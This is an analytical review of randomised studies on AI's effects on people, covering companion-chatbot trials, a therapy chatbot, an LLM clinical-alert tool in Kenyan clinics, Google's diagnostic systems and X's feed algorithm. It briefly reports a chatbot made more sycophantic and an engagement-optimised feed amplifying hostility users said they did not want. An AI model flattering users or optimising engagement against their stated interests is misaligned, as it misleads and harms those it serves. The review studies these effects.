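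Kirk and colleagues also report that 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which they call a signal of dependency. They estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a relationship-seeking version instead of a relationship-avoiding one, and one for every 11 when the conversations were also personal. "Dependency" is a strong word for this, because the researchers sorted people by whether two fitted trends went up or down, however slightly. One of the trends is based on a single question about sadness, and the average answer rose mainly in the last week, when everyone was about to lose access. The vector also made the model more sycophantic, so the trial can't fully separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

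This trial had no randomised group without a chatbot either. In a parallel study, 1,506 other people had a single session and were surveyed about a month later, but participants were not randomly assigned between the two studies.

### Patients on a waiting list

Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) did make such a comparison in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, which tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot built at Dartmouth College. They recruited 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder, and randomly assigned 106 to use Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. In the Therabot group, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% and symptoms of anxiety by 31%, both larger drops than in the waiting-list group.

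The waiting list shows roughly how much these patients would have improved anyway, but not what in Therabot helped them. People on a waiting list know that they are getting nothing, so some of the difference may come from attention and hope, which a much simpler program could also supply. Staff monitored the conversations and stepped in when a patient seemed at risk or Therabot gave a bad answer, so the researchers tested a chatbot supervised by clinicians. The result mostly shows that a chatbot built to relieve depression can do so. It leaves open what happens to lonely people who use a general chatbot built for other purposes.

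All three trials gave people a chatbot for about four weeks, which Phang and colleagues accept may be too short for changes in well-being to show. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed people for longer but did not randomise chatbot use. It surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters, and did so again about a year later. According to its subtitle, sustained companionship "predicts lower well-being through lower human interaction". Only 439 people (37%) answered the second survey, and 108 of those had stopped using chatbots. The researchers corrected for dropout with a statistical model of who returns, but such corrections depend on assumptions about why people leave. The study also has the same problem as the ChatGPT trial's findings on heavy users, because people may keep using an AI companion when their social lives are already shrinking.

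### Assigning people to a version that may harm them

ChatGPT had more than 400 million weekly users in early 2025, and OpenAI could have studied loneliness by running an A/B test on them. Phang and colleagues argue against this because they believe users should know about and opt in to any experiment on their emotional well-being, particularly when the researchers are looking for harm. They obtained informed consent for their trial, as did Kirk and colleagues for theirs.

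In medicine, researchers normally need more than patients' consent to assign treatments by chance. Experts must also be unsure which treatment is better, a condition called equipoise. The ChatGPT trial arguably met this condition. OpenAI's researchers suspected that voice would affect people more than text would, and the early results, if anything, favoured voice. But equipoise is an awkward fit for these studies, because a volunteer who talks to an engaging chatbot for $100 is not seeking treatment for an illness. If the researchers expect one version to do damage, they have to justify the study on the grounds that the damage is likely to be small and reversible, and that other people will benefit from the knowledge.

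Both trials required only short conversations, and the participants were adults who could leave. This is a better defence than arguing that participants face little they wouldn't meet at home because similar products are already on sale. A company could release a harmful feature and then cite the release as permission to experiment with it. The strongest dose in the Oxford trial was also well above that of a typical commercial model.

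Researchers could also test an intervention they expect to help, by recruiting people who already talk to a chatbot for hours a day and asking a random half to cut down. If heavy use is harmful, that half should improve. This design would test whether heavy use causes harm without making anybody a heavy user. Cutting down could itself cause distress, as some users of companion apps have reported when a service went down or changed, so participants would probably need to reduce their use gradually.

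Both teams took steps to protect participants during the month. Fang and colleagues watched for extreme use, offered sources of support and ended with an off-boarding procedure. Kirk and colleagues put a "Report Harm" button in every conversation. Pressing it ended the session and alerted the researchers, and participants did so only for technical problems. The researchers also gave participants educational material every week and, at the end, explained the study's aims and offered advice on relationships with AI.

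The button protects participants well against a shocking reply, but it offers little protection against dependence, because someone who is growing attached to a chatbot doesn't want to end the session. A stopping rule for that harm would have to rely on the weekly questionnaires. For instance, an independent committee could halt one condition if its participants' distress exceeded that of participants in the other conditions by an amount fixed in advance.

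Taking measurements can itself harm participants. At the end of the Oxford trial, the researchers told participants that the servers would shut down and offered them a chance to say goodbye to their AI. Of those who said goodbye to the coldest version, 15.8% felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% for the other versions.

Deciding whom to exclude is the hardest part of such a trial. Trials commonly turn away people with suicidal thoughts or psychosis, for good reasons, but a chatbot may be most likely to harm these people. Suppose that 1% of users are highly vulnerable, and that a month of use seriously harms a fifth of them and nobody else. A trial of 981 people that excluded nobody would include about ten vulnerable people and seriously harm about two, too few cases across nine conditions to show which version was responsible. A trial that screened them out would harm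 no one, and the rule of three would then put the rate of serious harm below about 0.3%. The true rate among all users, 0.2%, is within that limit, but the rate among vulnerable users is 20%.

Therabot's researchers could enrol people who were already unwell because they expected the chatbot to help and had staff ready to step in. Giving the same patients a companion designed to be as engaging as possible would be much harder to justify, so researchers will mostly have to study unwell people who chose such a companion themselves.

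## An AI assistant for clinicians in Kenyan clinics, studied twice

In the chatbot trials, the person at risk was the user, but when a clinician uses an AI system, the patient is also affected by the result. Penda Health, a social enterprise that runs 16 low-cost clinics in and around Nairobi, has twice let researchers study how the same tool, AI Consult, affects clinicians and patients.

Most Penda patients see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a supervised internship instead of a medical degree. The officer types notes into an electronic record during the visit. Each time she moves on from a field, such as the diagnosis or the prescription, the software sends the record so far, without the patient's name, to OpenAI's GPT-4o. Penda's instructions to the model include Kenyan treatment guidelines and examples of serious and minor problems. The model returns a colour,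 a reason and a suggested action. Green appears as a tick, and yellow as a bell that the officer can open or ignore. Red appears as a pop-up that she must acknowledge but need not act on. The patient never sees the alerts.

NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* describes a visit in which Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a baby with a fever and stuffy nose had a cold. The tool displayed a yellow alert to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard an abnormal sound, and a specialist confirmed a heart defect. Njeri says she would have sent him home without the alert. But she finds the tool's advice helpful only about half the time, so a study is needed to measure its effect across thousands of visits.

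### Fewer errors in the notes

Between January and April 2025, Penda gave AI Consult to a random half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, most of them from Penda and OpenAI, compared visits with and without the tool in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025). They report 39,849 visits, but their group counts, 20,589 with the tool and 18,990 without, add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives the first group as 20,859, which produces the larger total, so the 20,589 probably has two digits swapped, an error too small to affect the results.

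OpenAI selected 108 independent physicians, 29 of them from Kenya, to rate the records of 5,666 randomly chosen visits. They did not know which clinicians had the tool. They scored each part of the visit from 1 to 5, and a score of 1 or 2 counted as a clinically meaningful error. These are the results after a one-month settling-in period:

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | 95% confidence interval | Visits per error avoided |
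|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 31.8% | 21.9% to 40.5% | 11.3 |
| Choice of tests | 10.3% | 1.0% to 18.8% | 27.8 |
| Diagnosis | 16.0% | 6.9% to 24.2% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 12.7% | 6.8% to 18.3% | 13.9 |

The table also implies that, without the tool, about 57% of visits had a treatment error and about 35% had a diagnostic error. For treatment, avoiding one error in every 13.9 visits means a drop of 7.2 percentage points, which is 12.7% of about 57%. The diagnostic rate comes from the same calculation. Either care was often poor, the raters were strict, or the notes left out much of what the clinicians did. The raters also agreed only slightly more than chance (a kappa of 0.22 for treatment errors, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Since they didn't know which clinicians had the tool, their disagreements add noise but shouldn't favour either group.

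### Getting clinicians to act on the alerts

Clinicians had to click a button to open an earlier version of AI Consult, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. The new version ran automatically. Penda also ran it silently for clinicians without access, to count the alerts they would have received. The new version made little difference in the first month, when clinicians with and without access both left a red alert unresolved in 35% to 40% of visits.

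One practical obstacle was that alerts came slowly when many clinics were busy, until engineers got the average response time below three seconds. Another was that some clinicians wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect the medicine, too late for a warning about the prescription to be much use. Penda coached them to type during the visit and asked a respected colleague at each clinic to help the others. It also sent clinicians their own rates of unresolved red alerts, ranked against their peers. The unresolved rate fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at about 40% among those without it. In the first month the tool had reduced treatment errors by only 4.3% (95% interval −3.0% to 11.1%), so the 12.7% in the table is the effect of software and management together. Visits were also longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without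 it.

Ranking clinicians on unresolved alerts is risky because the model judges from the notes alone whether a problem is resolved, so a clinician can clear an alert by typing another sentence instead of changing the treatment. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without. The physicians who rated the visits saw only these notes. When GPT-4.1 rated the visits instead, the reduction in treatment errors was larger, at 21.5%. Korom and colleagues suggest that Goodhart's law may explain the difference, since a measure becomes less reliable once people aim for it. Longer notes probably don't explain the whole reduction, because the physicians also found fewer wrong prescriptions.

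### Randomising clinicians instead of patients

The effect on patients was less clear. Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, and 3.8% of those in the AI Consult group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not answer. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues set out to measure patients' outcomes properly in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026). They randomised 103 clinical officers, 52 to use the tool and 51 to work without it, and enrolled 9,691 patients at 16 clinics.

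Randomising patients, so that the same clinician had the tool for one patient and not for the next, would have made the tool's effect look smaller. Clinicians would have used what they learned from the tool on patients in the comparison group too. In the earlier study, the share of visits in which the first alert was red fell from 45% to 35% among clinicians with the tool, which suggests that they were learning to avoid common mistakes.

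The price of cluster randomisation is precision. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, since a careful clinician is careful with all of them, so each additional patient of hers adds less new information. The design effect measures the loss:

D = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of patients per clinician and r is the correlation between the outcomes of two patients who share a clinician. The trial had about 94 patients per clinician. If r is 0.01, as an illustration,

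D = 1 + 93 × 0.01 = 1.93

The 9,691 patients then give about as much precision as 5,000 individually randomised ones, and the confidence interval is √1.93, or about 1.4, times as wide as it would be if all 9,691 had been individually randomised. Agweyu and colleagues planned for a design effect of 1.5 with about 90 patients per clinician, which implies an r of about 0.006. On that assumption, their sample was equivalent to about 6,500 individually randomised patients.

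A more precise trial needs more clinicians, because enrolling more patients per clinician helps less and less. As m grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of clinicians divided by r. With r at 0.01, 103 clinicians could never be equivalent to more than 10,300 independent patients, even if they treated a million.

Randomising only 103 clinicians also left the groups unevenly spread across the clinics. At Penda's Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If patients at Zimmerman fare worse for reasons unrelated to AI, the raw totals will make the tool look worse than it is.

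Control clinicians may also have learned from the tool. They shared clinics with colleagues who used it, and a software error briefly gave some of them access. The trial began on 22 April 2025, in the same network as the earlier study and four days after that study ended. If the new assignment was independent of the old one, many of the control clinicians had just spent up to 11 weeks with AI Consult. Any lasting benefit to their practice would make the tool look less useful than it is.

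### Treatment failure within 14 days

The trial's primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which meant that a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Before enrolment began, the sponsor's summary, PATH's *Large Language Model-Assisted Clinicians versus Unassisted Clinicians in Clinical Decision Making* (2025), gave the aim as reducing return visits and emergency care. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which reported events were failures, without knowing which clinicians had used the tool.

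Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with AI Consult and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, which would mean equal odds, so the trial did not show a difference in either direction. The adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool, with a range from 13 fewer to one more.

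The raw and adjusted results point in opposite directions, so either alone can mislead readers. The 23% decrease in failures that NPR reports comes from the adjusted odds and is not statistically significant. A likely reason for the difference is that patients were spread unevenly across clinics. The adjusted figure is probably more reliable, but it deserves little weight because there were only 196 failures in total.

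The six physicians also rated 2,000 visits based on the notes and gave clearly better ratings to visits with AI Consult. The odds of a better rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (95% interval 1.28 to 2.36), 1.71 times for the treatment plan (1.25 to 2.34) and 1.68 times for the completeness of the notes (1.24 to 2.27).

The panel then reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. It rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. The rate of bad advice was therefore about 4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 6%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' choice was justified in only 284 cases, so by its standards they were not very good at deciding which advice to take.

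If a tool relies on clinicians to catch its mistakes, they must reject bad advice more often than good. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), another study of AI in African primary care, gives some reason to worry. The tool led clinicians to remove a risk completely in 118 visits, or 8.0% (95% interval 6.7% to 9.5%). But it also gave actively harmful recommendations in 115 visits, and 67 of them ended up in the final notes.

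Serious harm was rare in the trial. Fourteen patients in the group with the tool and 17 in the group without it went to hospital or died, and the reviewers did not attribute any of these cases to AI Consult. With zero attributed cases among 4,693 patients, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 0.06%, which would be around 250 cases a year across Penda's 400,000 annual visits. The true limit may be somewhat higher because patients of the same clinician are not independent.

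### Why better notes did not produce healthier patients

Ratings of notes are process measures, which record what clinicians do, whereas treatment failure is a patient outcome. Results on the two may have differed because failures were too rare for the trial to detect a realistic improvement. Agweyu and colleagues designed the trial to detect a fall from 2% to 1%, but the earlier study had found only 13% fewer treatment errors. If every failure came from such an error, a 13% reduction would lower the failure rate from 2% to 1.74%. Detecting that change with 80% power would require about 85,000 independent patients by the standard formula, or nearly 130,000 with a design effect of 1.5. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, gave NPR a similar estimate of 139,000.

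Even that calculation is optimistic, because many errors do no lasting damage. Raters in the earlier study found treatment errors in more than half of visits, yet only about 2% of the trial's patients had a treatment failure. An unnecessary antibiotic, for example, usually doesn't change how quickly someone recovers from a cold. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that many primary care illnesses clear up by themselves, so better reasoning may change outcomes very little.

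Fourteen days may also be too short to show the tool's benefits. Untreated high blood pressure can take years to cause a stroke, and the baby with the heart defect might have seemed no worse after two weeks. But if the benefits were delayed, clinicians using the tool should have found more of these slow conditions, and the trial showed little sign of that. The odds of a new diagnosis of high blood pressure were 0.85 times those in the control group (95% interval 0.67 to 1.08). The researchers also found no clear difference in the correct use of antibiotics or the diagnosis of malnutrition, although those comparisons included few patients.

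The notes may have improved more than the care did. Even from a thorough note, a reviewer can't tell whether the clinician missed something in the patient. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) tested this directly at two clinics in Nigeria in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*. Community health workers examined patients and drafted care plans, then revised them after feedback from a language model. A physician examined and treated the same patients, then compared the two plans without knowing which was which. Academic physicians who read a sample of the notes preferred the revised plans. The physicians who had met the patients saw little or no improvement, even though the health workers had changed the prescriptions in 54% of cases.

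Laboratory results were consistent with the on-site physicians' assessments. After the feedback, the health workers planned fewer malaria tests that would have come back negative, but more anaemia and urinary infection tests that would have. The planned tests would not have detected significantly more disease. The working paper has not been peer reviewed, and its result may not apply to Kenyan clinical officers, because the health workers said they would normally have referred the patient to a physician in 77% of cases. The study does show that blinded experts can prefer one set of notes to another even when the care it describes is no better.

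Clinicians in the trial may also have paid less attention to the alerts, because Agweyu and colleagues added no incentives to use the tool. The earlier study's best results came after weeks of coaching and rankings. The rarity of failures is enough to explain why the trial showed no visible benefit, so the trial is not strong evidence that the tool is useless. But the Nigerian result is a good reason not to treat the ratings as proof that care improved. A future trial could have a second clinician examine a random sample of patients after the visit, which would be much cheaper than enrolling 130,000 people.

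### Whose interests the outcomes represent

Expert ratings reflect the medical profession's standards, and the rate of unresolved alerts reflects what Penda's managers want from their staff. Treatment failure comes closest to what patients care about, though it also includes wrong prescriptions that patients may never notice. Patients' ratings were the same in both groups of the trial, with a median of 4 out of 5. Whoever pays for the medicines gained slightly, since antibiotic costs fell by $0.15 per patient (95% interval $0.04 to $0.25) and the model cost $0.04.

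These interests can conflict. In the earlier study, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than those who received only appropriate ones (7.9% against 12.3%). Korom and colleagues suspect that patients judge a visit partly by whether they get the medicine they wanted. A tool built to keep patients happy could encourage unnecessary antibiotics, and the resulting drug resistance would harm people who have never visited a Penda clinic. Both studies mainly tested competence, or whether the tool helps clinicians follow accepted practice. The finding about inappropriate medicines concerns alignment, because even a perfectly competent tool would have to follow either the patient's wish or the guideline.

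Consent also differed between the two studies. For the earlier study, Korom and colleagues used data only from patients who had signed Penda's general consent form, which allows research on records without names. These patients accounted for 78% of eligible visits. The Amref Health Africa Ethical and Scientific Review Committee approved the study and required no further consent because Penda was introducing the tool anyway. The Ministry of Health, the Digital Health Agency and Nairobi County also approved it. For the trial, research assistants obtained written consent from clinicians, and from patients or their guardians before the visit. They told patients that an AI tool would assist clinicians, but not which group the patients were in. The same Amref committee approved the trial, and two counties and the national research commission authorised it.

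OpenAI funded the earlier study, helped analyse it and sells the model that the tool uses. The Gates Foundation funded the trial and had no role in its design or analysis. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, and two of the trial's authors hold stock options in Penda.

The silent alerts in the earlier study raise a harder ethical problem than the consent form does. A young adult with chest pain and a fast heartbeat died after seeing a clinician who did not have access to the tool. The software had logged several red alerts calling for closer examination, but nobody at the clinic could see them. A baby in the group with access also died after red alerts, at a time when the pop-ups did not appear reliably. Korom and colleagues judged that correct use of the tool might have prevented both deaths. Nobody knew in advance that the alerts were good enough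 to rely on, which is the usual justification for a control group. Still, researchers who log warnings in real time could send the most severe ones to a supervising doctor. That would slightly weaken the comparison, but whether a doctor saw a severe warning would no longer depend on which clinician the patient happened to see.

An independent safety board monitored the trial, with an early review after the first 1,000 patients, and could recommend stopping it. However, the researchers set no formal stopping rule for efficacy.

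### Google's systems in Thai and American clinics

An older study shows how a good model can fail in a clinic for practical reasons. In 2020, Emma Beede and colleagues at Google described how nurses in 11 Thai clinics used the company's software to screen photographs for diabetic retinopathy, eye damage that can cause blindness. The software had matched specialists on good photographs, but it rejected about a fifth of the photographs the nurses took, often in poorly lit rooms. Refusing to grade blurred photographs protects the software's accuracy, but patients whose photographs were rejected had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean missing a day's work. Slow internet connections also held up the queue. The researchers watched and interviewed nurses, and a study of that kind can't show whether the software saved anyone's sight.

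Google's newer system, AMIE, talks to patients directly, so no clinician filters its advice before they read it. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested it with 100 adults who had urgent-care appointments at a Boston hospital's primary care practice. The hospital's ethics board approved the study and the patients gave written consent. Up to five days before the appointment, each patient described the problem to AMIE in a text chat and received a list of possible diagnoses to discuss with the doctor. Another physician watched every chat live and could stop it if there was a risk of harm to the patient or others, if AMIE gave potentially harmful advice, or if the patient became seriously distressed or asked to stop.

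The physicians never had to stop a chat, though they stepped in with comments three times, once to explain when the patient should seek emergency care. With no stops among 100 patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, by the rule of three. The sample also left out pregnant women, people with mental health complaints and anyone who could only use a phone.

AMIE's list included the final diagnosis in 88 of 98 cases (90%). That figure may overstate AMIE's accuracy, because the doctors received the chat and the list before the appointment, which could have made them more likely to settle on one of its suggestions. In 52 cases, no diagnostic test confirmed the final diagnosis. Evaluators who did not know the source rated AMIE's treatment plans about as safe as the doctors' but less practical and less cost-effective. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that patients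 were better off for having used AMIE. It also can't show that AMIE would be safe without a doctor watching, and a clinic that needs a doctor to watch every chat would not save any doctors' time.

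## Do social media feeds show people what they want? Experiments on X

Researchers can check a clinical tool against medical guidelines, but a social media feed has no equivalent because it is supposed to show each person what they want to see. X, formerly Twitter, ranks posts by how likely the user is to engage with them. In April 2023 its algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement, including reposting, replying and lingering on a post for at least two minutes. Platforms earn most of their revenue from advertising, according to ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), so they have a reason to favour whatever keeps people looking. Feeds are an unusually direct case for studying alignment because researchers know roughly what the system optimises and can ask users whether they want the result.

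Economists distinguish between revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, and stated preferences, which people report when asked. An engagement-based feed relies on revealed preferences, so an angry reply counts in favour of showing more posts of the same kind.

### Rating the algorithm's choices post by post

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared the two kinds of preference among 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. PNAS Nexus published the study in 2025. Each participant installed a browser extension that collected the first ten posts the algorithm had chosen for them, behind an overlay that stopped them from reading the posts early. As a chronological baseline, the researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the participant followed. People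 who follow angry accounts will see angry posts in either feed, so the comparison isolates what the algorithm adds.

Participants then rated all of the roughly 20 posts, mixed together in random order. They reported the emotions in each post, how it made them feel, and whether they wanted to see posts like it. For political posts, they also said whether the author was hostile to the other political side and how the post changed their own view of that side.

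The table gives the difference between the algorithm's posts and the chronological ones, in standard deviations (SD).

| What participants rated | Algorithm minus chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger in the post, all posts | +0.47 |
| Anger in the post, political posts | +0.75 |
| Anger felt by the reader, political posts | +0.37 |
| Hostility to the reader's political opponents or other out-group | +0.24 |
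| Reader's view of the other political side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such posts, all posts | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such posts, political posts | −0.18 |

The algorithm's political posts were much angrier than those in the chronological feed and slightly less welcome. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.75 SD would mean that a random political post from the algorithm was angrier than a random chronological one about 70% of the time. A gap of −0.18 SD would mean that participants preferred the algorithm's political post about 45% of the time. These percentages are rough because the rating scales were coarse.

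Participants liked the algorithm's posts slightly more overall, so it presumably did better outside politics. In Twitter's own A/B tests, it also kept people on the site longer. The case that the algorithm is misaligned therefore rests mostly on political posts, where it increased engagement by showing people things they said they didn't want.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences, using the ten posts that each participant rated highest. It contained less anger and partisanship than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it had fewer posts from the other political side and fewer attacks on the participant's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common in both feeds. Giving people what they ask for could therefore make their feeds more one-sided. When the researchers broke ties between equally rated posts in favour of the less hostile one, hostility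 fell sharply without this side effect. But the simulation could choose from only about 20 posts, half of them selected for engagement, whereas a real platform has millions.

### Re-ranking a feed without the platform's help

Ratings of single posts can't show what a different feed would do to people over time. To find out, researchers have to change the feed, and until recently only the platforms could do that. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, found a way around this with a browser extension that works on X's website. Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the steps:

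1. When a participant opened the "For You" feed, the extension intercepted the batch of about 35 posts from X before the browser displayed it, and sent it to the researchers' server.
2. A small language model picked out the political posts.
3. A larger one, GPT-3.5, checked each political post for eight features, such as dislike of the other party's supporters, support for partisan violence and opposition to working with the other party. A post with at least four of them counted as hostile.
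4. The server moved the hostile posts down the feed, or added an extra one, and sent the batch back to the browser.

The distance a post moved was its position times its score times ten. A post in third place with five of the eight features would drop 150 places. Half of the participants saw fewer than 94 posts a day, so most would never scroll that far. Co-author Chenyan Jia told Northeastern University that the team didn't remove any posts because doing so might have raised concerns about censorship.

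Adding hostile posts was harder because the researchers did not have access to all of X's posts. They used posts that X had recommended to other participants of the same party in the previous 24 hours. The control groups' posts passed through the same server and came back in their original order, so everyone had the same delay of about three seconds when first opening the feed.

The study ran for ten days in the summer of 2024, during the US presidential campaign. For the first three days nobody's feed changed. Of the 1,256 people who finished, 727 were in an experiment that reduced hostile posts and 529 were in one that increased them. Each experiment had its own control group. Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm).

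Participants who saw fewer hostile posts ended 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group (95% interval 0.2 to 4.1), and those who saw more ended 2.5 degrees colder (0.2 to 4.8). Each interval only just excludes zero, but chance is a less likely explanation because the results of two separate experiments went in the predicted directions. Piccardi and colleagues compare the change to about three years of rising hostility between American parties, which makes it sound larger than it would feel to any one person. Nobody measured whether the change lasted beyond the day after the study.

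In short surveys inside the feed, people who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger (by 5.1 points out of 100) and less sadness (by 3.7 points), while those who saw more reported similar increases. These effects on emotion had disappeared by the final survey.

The preprint reports no significant change in time spent, visits, likes or reposts among people with the calmer feed. The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that in the published study, people with calmer feeds spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes. The two accounts are compatible if the effect is small, since the preprint's differences were mostly in the same direction. Even a small drop in engagement could matter to X, which sells advertising.

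Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether participants preferred the calmer feed. Their result is relevant to alignment only if people would endorse feeling warmer towards their opponents, and some partisans think their opponents deserve coldness. Milli and colleagues cite some support for this assumption, a survey in which US adults said that platforms amplify hostile content and should not. Northwestern University's *Researchers found that diversifying social feeds cut exposure to toxic content* (2026) describes a more direct test, a two-month comparison of an engagement-based feed, a chronological one and one that gave less prominence to toxic posts and people who post constantly. The researchers surveyed participants every week and found that the third feed reduced toxic content while people enjoyed the platform just as much.

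A university ethics board approved the re-ranking study, and participants gave informed consent, unlike the targets of covert experiments on some platforms. Participants knew that their feeds would change but not in which direction. The researchers argue that adding hostile posts created no extra risk because the posts were already on X. This argument is weak because participants might otherwise never have seen those posts, and seeing them made people angrier. A better defence is that the study added only about 11 posts a day and people could leave whenever they liked.

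### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (*Nature*, 2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid American users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 completed the study. Beforehand, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed, which was the default, and 24% the chronological one, so the researchers could measure the effects of starting to use the algorithm separately from the effects of stopping.

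Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithm increased people's use of X by 0.14 SD compared with staying on the chronological feed. It also moved them towards conservative positions on policy priorities, the criminal investigations into Donald Trump and the war in Ukraine, with a shift of 0.12 SD on an index of all these attitudes (95% interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching from the algorithm to the chronological feed had almost no effect on the same index (0.02 SD), although that comparison included three times as many people.

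The accounts people followed may explain the difference. The algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58% fewer by news organisations. People who started using it followed more conservative activists, and they would have kept seeing those activists' posts after returning to the chronological feed. Alternatively, people who had chosen the chronological feed before the study may react differently. They were older and more educated on average. Adjusting for such traits didn't remove the difference, but the researchers couldn't adjust for traits they hadn't measured.

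This finding complicates the study by Milli and colleagues, which used the chronological feed to represent users' own choices. If the algorithm has already influenced whom people follow, it has partly shaped the chronological feed too, and comparing the two feeds may understate its total effect. Milli and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

Across the studies, the algorithm increases engagement and changes the political content people see. The results on hostility between parties seem to conflict. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect in either direction, with precise estimates, whereas Piccardi and colleagues found one within days. The most likely reason is that they changed different things. The browser extension used by Piccardi and colleagues cut hostile posts by 91%. Switching to a chronological feed changes nearly everything people see but reduces hostility far less, judging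 by the 0.24 SD gap that Milli and colleagues measured. Timing may also matter, since one study took place during a presidential campaign and the other a year earlier. The finding that individual posts make readers think worse of the other side is compatible with both results, because a reaction to one post may fade within minutes.

### Is what people say truer than what they do?

The main objection to this research is that stated preferences may be no more accurate than behaviour. A man may tell a researcher that he wants fewer political arguments in his feed because it sounds good, then spend half an hour reading one. On this view, the reading is better evidence of what he wants, because he gave up half an hour to do it and gave up nothing to answer the researcher.

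But the half-hour shows only that the argument held his attention, and he may have been angry throughout. Behaviour also depends on what the platform makes easy. Three-quarters of the users in the *Nature* study were on the algorithmic feed before the study began, but that feed was the default, and many may never have thought about the setting.

The participants in Milli and colleagues' study don't seem to have been trying to sound good, either. Someone trying to impress a researcher would probably object to hostility in general, but they mostly objected to hostility towards their own side. They also approved of the algorithm's posts overall. Neither point is conclusive, since committed partisans may consider attacks on the other side respectable.

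In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) compare the feeds of 715 American users with a third standard, the basic values people say they hold. They call engagement at best an indirect proxy for those values and trace the feed's misalignment to tensions in engagement itself. If so, part of the problem is that users' own motives conflict, and predicting their clicks more accurately wouldn't fix that part.

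Three experiments could help separate sincere survey answers from flattering ones. Researchers could vary how private the survey is. If people ask for calmer feeds only when they think someone will read their answers, they are probably trying to look good. Researchers could also give participants the feed they ask for over the next month, so that people who would otherwise answer to look good have a reason to be honest. A third experiment would add a delay of a few seconds before a hostile post opens. If people stop opening such posts but still open others, their earlier clicks were probably impulses.

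The most useful evidence would come from people who have used both feeds. Researchers could give each person a month of each, in random order, then let them choose which to keep and ask a few weeks later whether they were glad of the choice. If people say they prefer the calmer feed but keep going back to the other, that would strengthen the objection, but it could also mean that they find the other feed hard to resist. A final question about regret would help distinguish between these explanations.

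Existing studies come close to this, but participants had outside reasons to use X or stay on a particular feed. In the re-ranking experiment, the researchers asked everyone to use X daily and sent a reminder each evening. People with fewer hostile posts visited about as often as their control group (1.49 sessions a day against 1.53), but because of the requests and reminders, this may not show whether hostility brings people back. Gauthier and colleagues paid people to stay on their assigned feed. An easy improvement would be to record which feed people use once the payments stop.

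### Desktop volunteers and everybody else

Browser extensions work on computers, but many people use X mainly on their phones. Of the 4,293 people who began screening for the re-ranking study on one recruitment site, only 1,753 installed the extension and opened X. Most of the others had an unsupported device or browser. The study also excluded anyone whose feed was less than 5% political, about a quarter of those screened. Two-thirds of those who finished were Democrats. In the earlier rating study, 53% of participants were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a national survey. People who let researchers' software read their feed may also differ from other users in ways that nobody has measured.

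Experiments of ten days or seven weeks are short compared with the years people spend on a platform. They could understate the long-term effect of a calmer feed if it grows with time, or overstate it if people get used to the change.

All these experiments also changed the feeds of only a tiny fraction of users, so everyone else went on posting as before. If X moved hostile posts down for everybody, the people who write them would get fewer likes and might write fewer of them, so the effect could be much larger than in the experiments. Those people might also learn to express the same hostility in words that the classifier misses. Outside researchers with a browser extension can't measure this, but a platform could do so by randomising whole communities of users who mostly follow one another, much as the Kenyan trial randomised clinicians instead of patients.

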